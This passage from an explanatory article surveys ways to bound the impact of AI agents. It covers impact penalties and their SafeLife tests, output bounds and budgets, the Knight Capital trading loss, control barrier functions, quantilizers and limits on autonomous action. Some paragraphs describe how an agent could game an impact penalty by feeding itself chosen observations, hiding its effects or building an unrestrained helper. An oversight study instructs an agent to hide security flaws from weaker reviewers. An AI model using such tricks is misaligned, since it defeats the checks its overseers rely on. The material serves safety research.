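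There may be no safe value. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if news of anything the AI does would spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI, the AI may have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful. It proves, in a simplified setting, that an agent with an imperfect goal can do better than one with no information about the goal if its capabilities are constrained enough, though someone still has to find the right amount of constraint.

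Describing the world more coarsely can make the measured impact of harmless actions smaller. For example, an agent that forecasts online sales can track total demand without modelling each customer. But coarse descriptions still include large events such as storms. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from switching to a finer description, in which case its designers would no longer control the level of detail.

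Another approach is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason he votes for Alice, who wins. Compared with the history in which he had biscuits, the impact is huge. But nobody could have predicted this effect, so Alice's chance of winning beforehand was about the same with either breakfast, and comparing probabilities gives an impact close to zero. Lindner and colleagues liked this idea but knew of no implementation in 2021.

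Impact regularization also works less well as agents get better at forecasting. An AI that could predict the voter's reaction would calculate a large impact for apricots, even if its only goal was to make breakfast. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues expect highly capable agents to have a stronger incentive to do nothing. They don't recommend limiting foresight, because agents need it to avoid doing harm.

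### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The early gridworlds had dozens of states, while the SafeLife test environments have billions. SafeLife is a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking near it. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

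Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent used a million steps to learn how well it could pursue this goal and 3.9 million to learn its real task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (The schedule differed slightly in some tasks.) The real task was to build or remove certain patterns. The hidden measure of side effects was how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored.

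| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from the start, disturbed fewer green cells than the AUP agent in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. This was the starting-state problem again, because the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

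These results are encouraging but uneven. Most tests used the same eight levels the agents had trained on. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the first set, and the results varied with the randomly generated levels. When every episode used a new level, AUP agents still caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty, but more than AUP agents trained on eight levels. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

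### Whose options, and who measures them

In the 2019 gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. Turner and colleagues argue that breaking things makes most goals harder to achieve, including the ones people have, so it shouldn't matter much which goals the designer picks. In SafeLife, though, one auxiliary goal worked well and, to their surprise, four or eight worked worse. Replacing the learned goal with a random function of the screen also gave poor results in most tasks.

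A deeper objection is that the agent's options differ from people's. An agent that locks everyone else out of a building and keeps the key may lose no options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this distinction and gives a limit on harm to the people affected priority over the agent's task. Turner's 2018 post treats the agent's abilities as a stand-in for ours, because ours are complicated to specify. Turner later saw power-seeking as the main danger and suggested penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, a penalty that would need no auxiliary goals.

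An agent can also try to reduce the measured penalty without reducing its impact, and Turner's post lists several ways. The agent could build a device that feeds it observations chosen to keep its auxiliary scores constant while it pursues its task without restraint. It could also hide its effects so that people don't react to them. One reader suggested that it could build a powerful helper that works on the main task but would switch to an auxiliary goal on request. The agent's measured abilities might then hardly change, although the helper could do anything.

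Turner responded by adding a very high penalty for any action that doesn't make the task more achievable than doing nothing would. He expected each of these tricks to include at least one such action. Another reader objected that answering examples one by one doesn't show that the measure captures impact, and asked for an argument that covers all possible cases. That demand seems fair, because the measure is meant to restrain an agent that is better than its designers at finding loopholes.

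The opposite worry, raised in the same discussion, is that a safe agent might be useless. A penalty always high enough to prevent any action would meet almost all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure. Turner proposes starting with a very small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful, though he concedes that people might be tempted to raise it too far. For tasks that require a large effect, such as aiming the laser at the asteroid, Armstrong and Levinstein prefer targeted exceptions. In one of them, an AI picks one of a thousand shares and is penalized only for differences from a world in which a random pick also turned out best. This lets it raise the chance of a good pick but still discourages it from changing much else.

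Measures that ignore human values can also favor the more harmful of two actions. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. A contributor to the 2019 LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* accepts that a useful measure may have to include some human values, but still considers the approach worthwhile if designing such a measure is easier than teaching a machine everything people care about.

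### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Recent work has mostly adapted parts of the idea. Nayebi's framework for corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown) includes a form of AUP based on the agent's beliefs about the state. Heitzig and Potham's work on preserving human empowerment addresses the objection about whose options count. There is still little evidence on how relative reachability or the original AUP would perform at scales much larger than SafeLife's.

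Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did test a descendant of AUP on language-model agents. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with reviewers, who give each proposed action a score q_i. With a₀ for a cautious default action, the system picks the action with the highest value of

utility(a) − λ × Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.

It also adjusts λ as it goes:

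new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when one action in twenty is harmful.

In the main test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort, for each of 300 real software problems. The quickest patch was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each saw the patch and four random files.

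| Method | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to its target, but the reviewers seem to have contributed little. Choosing at random between the quickest and the most thorough patch would solve about 13.5% of the problems with the odds set to give 5% flaws, and about 18.5% with the odds set to give 21%. Adjusting λ could therefore account for most of the result. The method did better in a text-based game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, it cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% and earned about as much reward as an agent with no penalty.

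The penalty also measures how differently reviewers rate two actions rather than the actions' consequences, so a harmful patch that looks ordinary to reviewers incurs no extra penalty. To adjust λ, the system must learn afterwards whether each action did harm. That was easy here because the researchers had planted the flaws, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice such feedback is often sparse or unreliable. They also say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

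Their guarantee limits the average rate of harm, not the total. An agent that submits a million patches can meet a 5% target even if about 50,000 of them are harmful.

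## Limits that do bound consequences, and what they assume

Impact penalties work only if the agent pursues its stated objective and the impact measure captures what people care about. An output bound doesn't depend on either assumption, and in the right environment its guarantee holds for every controller, including a hostile one.

### When an output bound is enough

Suppose an AI controls a heater in a small greenhouse. The heater can deliver anything from 0 to 2 kilowatts. For every degree that it warms the air, the greenhouse loses an extra 0.2 kilowatts through its walls. At 10 degrees of extra warmth, heat escapes as fast as the heater can supply it, so

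extra warmth ≤ gain × M = 5 degrees per kilowatt × 2 kilowatts = 10 degrees.

If the unheated greenhouse never gets hotter than 25 °C, the heated one never gets hotter than 35 °C. Plants that survive up to 40 °C are then safe from overheating, whatever the controller does and however long it runs.

None of the four failures can occur here. Heat leaks out, so repeated outputs don't accumulate, and nothing in the greenhouse amplifies the warmth. The highest temperature the greenhouse can reach is 5 degrees below the dangerous threshold, and nobody reads the heater's setting as a message.

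A short time horizon can limit the temperature rise, as leaky walls can. Suppose the gardener doesn't know how fast heat escapes but knows that warming the greenhouse and its soil by one degree takes 1 kilowatt-hour. An hour at full power then adds at most 2 degrees, even if no heat escapes.

The gardener can enforce this kind of guarantee cheaply by buying a small heater, whose power limit no software can override. The guarantee is also easy to check. The worst controller for overheating leaves the heater on full, so a single long test at full power in the hottest weather covers every other controller too.

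But the guarantee only limits extra warmth, so it doesn't help if the controller leaves the heater off during a frost. It also assumes that the walls don't become better insulated. If the gardener adds insulation that halves the heat loss, the extra warmth can reach 20 degrees and the greenhouse 45 °C, even with the same AI and heater.

### Cumulative budgets

The pumped tank spills because nothing drains the surplus. A *cumulative budget* deals with this by limiting the total of all outputs. Let B be the budget and K the most that the environment can enlarge one unit of output. Then

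impact ≤ K·|u_0| + K·|u_1| + K·|u_2| + … ≤ K·B.

In the pumped tank, K is 1 because each litre pumped in adds one litre to the tank. The tank has room for 300 more litres, so a total budget of 250 litres prevents a spill however long the pump runs.

A budget has drawbacks that a bound on each output doesn't. A valve that alternates between +1 and −1 litres per minute uses up a 250-litre budget in 250 minutes and then has to stop, even though the tank's level has hardly changed. If the budget renews every day, the tank can spill on the second day. Copies of a controller also have to share one budget, since ten controllers with 250 litres each could add 2,500 litres.

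K also has to be finite. For the worm that grows by 10% at each step, no single K works for every horizon.

### Knight Capital

A budget also works only if someone keeps count. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because part of its software had stopped counting. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

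Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill them. One piece of its code counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in the router's program and didn't test whether the old code still worked.

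In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated the old code. On 1 August, orders that reached the missed server with that switch on started the old code, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router.

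In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second, averaging only about 100 shares each. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion (a bet that their prices would fall).

Knight had limits. One capped the price of each order, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It also would not have limited the number of trades. Another set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order, and the total reached more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which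 then started running the old code too.

The loss came to about 7% of the unwanted positions. If software had enforced the $2 million limit, the same percentage would have cost Knight about $140,000. That figure is K·B with K = 0.07 and B = $2 million, and K is an assumption about prices. K can't exceed 1 for shares that a firm owns, because a share can't lose more than its whole value, but it has no ceiling for shares sold short. Knight's own trading also moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks where it made up over half the volume, so K probably rose as the positions grew.

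The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, requires both kinds of limit. Brokers must reject orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period. They must also reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate", for each customer and for the firm.

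The SEC found that Knight had violated both requirements. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

Firms with many systems still find it hard to keep a correct total. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that rely on several separate controls and fail to consider them together. The effective practices it lists include monitoring how far a series of child orders, the smaller orders split from a large one, has moved the price.

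### Limits on the state

A budget limits what goes into the environment. Engineers can also limit the state directly, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS to switch off once the stabilizer had moved too far.

It isn't enough to require that the state be acceptable now. A car that is 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres a second hasn't crashed yet, but its brakes can't save it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore define a *safe set* as a set of acceptable states from which some permitted sequence of outputs keeps the system inside the set. If the brakes can slow the car by at most b metres a second each second, a car at speed v is in the safe set only if

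distance to the wall ≥ v²/(2b).

If a car's maximum braking deceleration b is 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With brakes half as strong it needs 80 metres, so a tighter output bound shrinks the set of safe states.

A system's *reachable set* contains every state it can get to with its permitted outputs. An output bound is enough by itself if the reachable set contains no unsafe states, as in the greenhouse. For the pumped tank, the reachable levels after t minutes run from 300 − t to 300 + t litres, so the tank can spill once t passes 300.

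Where the reachable set does include unsafe states, the controller needs a rule for avoiding them. A *control barrier function*, written h, is one way to supply it. Its value is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every state x some permitted output u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

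Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. Under some smoothness conditions, if the controller always picks outputs that satisfy the inequality, the system never leaves the safe set.

For the pumped tank, h can be the room left, 600 − x, where x is the number of litres in the tank. The valve acts once a minute, so the rule can be that no minute may use up more than a tenth of the room:

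u ≤ 0.1 × (600 − x).

At 300 litres, this permits 30 litres a minute, far more than the valve can deliver. It permits 1 litre a minute at 590 litres, 0.5 at 595 and none at 600. A controller built to flood the room could add a litre a minute for 290 minutes. After that, the remaining capacity would shrink from 10 litres to 9, then to 8.1, and so on, without ever reaching zero.

Engineers usually put such a rule into a *safety filter*, software that checks each proposed output and changes only those that break the rule. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out, a safety filter is independent of the controller. It therefore keeps the main appeal of an output bound, which is that nobody has to trust or understand the controller.

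People do have to trust the model of the environment. Suppose a leaking pipe adds half a litre a minute to the tank, and the model leaves it out. If the controller adds water as fast as the filter allows, the tank spills about 11 minutes after the level reaches 590. Setting h to 595 − x prevents this, because the filter then makes the valve remove water whenever the level is above 595 litres, which keeps it from passing 600. But choosing that margin requires knowing that the leak adds no more than half a litre a minute. If it adds more than 1 litre a minute, no filter can prevent a spill, because the valve can't remove water that fast.

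Good models also require more computation as the environment grows. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe a standard method that calculates the largest safe set on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a car described by five variables needs 10 billion grid points, and each additional variable multiplies that number by 100.

Some newer methods learn a barrier function from a simulator and don't need equations, but they rely on the simulator and the training being sound. In one racing test by Wang, Cohen and colleagues, a learned filter was safe in every trial after most training runs, but in only 94% of trials after one run. Another filter was safe in just 73% of trials, even though its barrier function rarely marked an unsafe state as safe. They suspect approximation errors. They also warn that statistical guarantees for learned filters no longer hold if conditions in use differ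 from those in the test.

These methods work on drones, cars and walking robots, where distance and speed describe most of what matters. Nobody knows how to write down h for an agent with access to a company's email. The value of h would have to turn negative before a message reached the wrong person, so computing it would require a way to identify wrong recipients.

### Limits relative to a trusted policy

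Another approach avoids modelling the environment by comparing the agent's *policy* (the rule that gives the probability of each action) with one people already trust, such as the way experienced staff do the job. If the trusted policy almost never causes a disaster, an agent that stays close to it should rarely cause one either, however the disaster comes about.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* makes this precise. It ranks the actions of a trusted policy by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random instead of searching for the best possible action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, motivates the design with an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

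Suppose the trusted policy takes action a with probability D(a). The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Its probability of taking a is therefore D(a)/q or less. Adding up over all the actions that could lead to some event gives

probability under the quantilizer ≤ (probability under the trusted policy)/q.

If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound covers disasters that come from amplification, thresholds or a misread message, as long as the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The bound holds even if nobody understands how an action would lead to disaster. To rely on it, someone has to know that the trusted policy's risk is one in a million, which is hard to show by counting failures.

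Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of hidden costs, meaning harms that the score leaves out. If these average k under the trusted policy, they average at most k/q under the quantilizer. This holds only if the score leaves out no benefits. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally likely actions each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the last has a hidden cost of 99. The trusted policy's average hidden cost is then zero, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might choose the last action every time. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the trusted policy exactly has any guarantee.

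Carey also tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulated-robot tasks with misleading scores. In all three, they did better at the real goal than a program that simply maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy that the theorem describes.

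Repetition weakens the limit quickly. If an agent quantilizes each of n choices separately, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of (1/q)^n. With q at 0.1, six choices can make a one-in-a-million sequence certain. The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans and picking from the best tenth, which applies the factor of 10 only once. But this makes the agent less capable, because a plan in the best tenth overall is usually much worse than one built from six steps that are each in the best tenth.

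A limit on total *divergence* handles long sequences in a different way. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, an online post, proposes running a powerful model alongside a trusted one and blending their probabilities for each output, so that the blend never strays too far from the trusted model. It measures the distance by

divergence = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/T(a)),

where P is the blended policy, T is the trusted one and the sum runs over all actions. The unit is the *nat*. The expected divergences of successive steps add up, so a designer can set one budget for a whole run. Nothing that happens afterwards in the world can differ by more than this budget, if one measures the difference in the same way.

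That sounds strong, but the limit on rare disasters is weak. Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and the budget is 1 nat. The highest chance p that the blended policy can have satisfies

p × ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.999999) = 1.

At p = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or about 1.09, and the second is 0.905 × ln(0.905), or about −0.09. They add up to about 1, so the chance of disaster can rise to about 9.5%. If the trusted policy were a thousand times safer, the chance could still rise to about 5.9%.

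A quantilizer with q at 0.37 also has a divergence of at most 1 nat, but it can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 2.7 in a million, because it limits the increase in probability of every action. A divergence budget of 1 nat limits only an average across actions, so a policy can stay within it by behaving exactly as the trusted one does about 90% of the time and causing the disaster the rest of the time.

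The post acknowledges that its bounds are very weak in this respect. In one commenter's example, an act that the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of committing adds a penalty of only ln(1 trillion), about 28 nats. The commenter suggests allowing only the safe model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%, and argues that this would rule out any deadly action that the safe model has at most a 1% chance of taking. The argument fails if the safe model spreads its probability evenly, because with 100 equally likely actions, the 98 that remain could include the deadly one. But removing unlikely actions altogether does prevent some disasters that a budget of 1 nat would allow.

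### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

The limits so far apply to what an agent does. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The paper argues that the state of the world is hard to observe, and nobody can list the features that would warn of a global catastrophe, but developers choose which actions an agent can take, and the agent can count them.

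Under the proposal, developers would exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves. They would then raise, step by step, the limit on how many actions the agent may take before it has to consult a person. The limit may be set at T actions if there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk. A developer would give regulators a list of permitted actions, the limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

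A limit like this shortens the horizon, which helps wherever harm accumulates. In the pumped tank, a limit of 200 one-minute actions prevents a spill if someone then restores the level. If the reviewer just approves another 200, the tank spills during the second run. Osogami asks that a sequence be safe from any state that people would normally encounter without the agent, but the second run starts from a state the agent has already changed. The reviewer therefore has to check the state, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

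Extending the limit one step at a time also assumes that risk rises smoothly. The pumped tank can run at full flow for 300 minutes without spilling, then overflow in the next minute. Testing every shorter sequence isn't feasible, since an agent with five permitted actions has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. In practice, only a sample would be tested, and rare failures would be as hard to detect as in any other test.

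Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further work and acknowledges several gaps. It isn't clear what counts as one action, since an agent allowed to run code can put a thousand steps into a single script. Several agents may work towards the same result without knowing about one another, and Osogami has no solution for that. How to make sure an agent stops at its limit is also an open question. The proposal would slow the growth of AI autonomy, as Osogami intends.

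Some AI safety researchers want to build *bounded AI*, systems whose abilities are deliberately limited. Such a system would be very good in one field but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and people could stop it before its effects became serious. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, roughly fits this description. It has helped biologists greatly, and it can't make plans.

The proposal depends on separating useful abilities from dangerous ones, but in medicine or software engineering the same knowledge often supports both. Its supporters accept that people must understand a field well before they can bound a system's effects in it, which rules out some of the uses they would value most, such as automating AI safety research. A limited model can also gain abilities when someone connects it to other software. The most practical objection is that bounded systems don't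 stop others from building unbounded ones, though supporters hope that useful bounded systems would weaken the incentive to do so.

### The limits compared

The table also includes the small-gain condition and impact penalties from earlier sections. The last column lists the failures that remain possible even if the assumptions hold.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it presupposes | Failures it leaves open |
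|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound alone | The size of each output | Nothing about the environment | All four |
| Output bound with a known gain | The difference the outputs make to the state | A finite gain over the whole horizon, which stays the same | Thresholds within reach, and interpretation |
| Cumulative budget | Total output, and impact up to K·B | A finite K, a correct count, and one budget for all copies | Thresholds within reach, and interpretation |
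| Small-gain condition | How far signals grow around a loop | Known gains for every part and a complete list of connections | Thresholds within reach, and interpretation |
| Control barrier function | The state itself | An accurate model, good measurements and strong enough outputs | Interpretation, unless the model includes people's reactions |
| Impact penalty | Predicted deviation from a baseline | An agent that pursues its objective, and a measure that captures harm | Repetition, if the penalty covers only the latest step |
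| Quantilizer | How much likelier any event becomes than under a trusted policy | A trusted policy with a known, very low risk | Repetition, because the factor multiplies with each choice |
| Divergence budget | Average departure from a trusted policy over a whole run | The same, and a risk so low that even a large increase is tolerable | Amplification, thresholds and interpretation, through rare actions |
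| Limit on autonomous actions | The number of steps between human checks | Harmless single actions, and a reviewer who checks and restores the state | Amplification, thresholds and interpretation within one run |
| Bounded AI | What the system is able to do | Useful abilities that people can separate from dangerous ones | All four, by accident rather than by plan |
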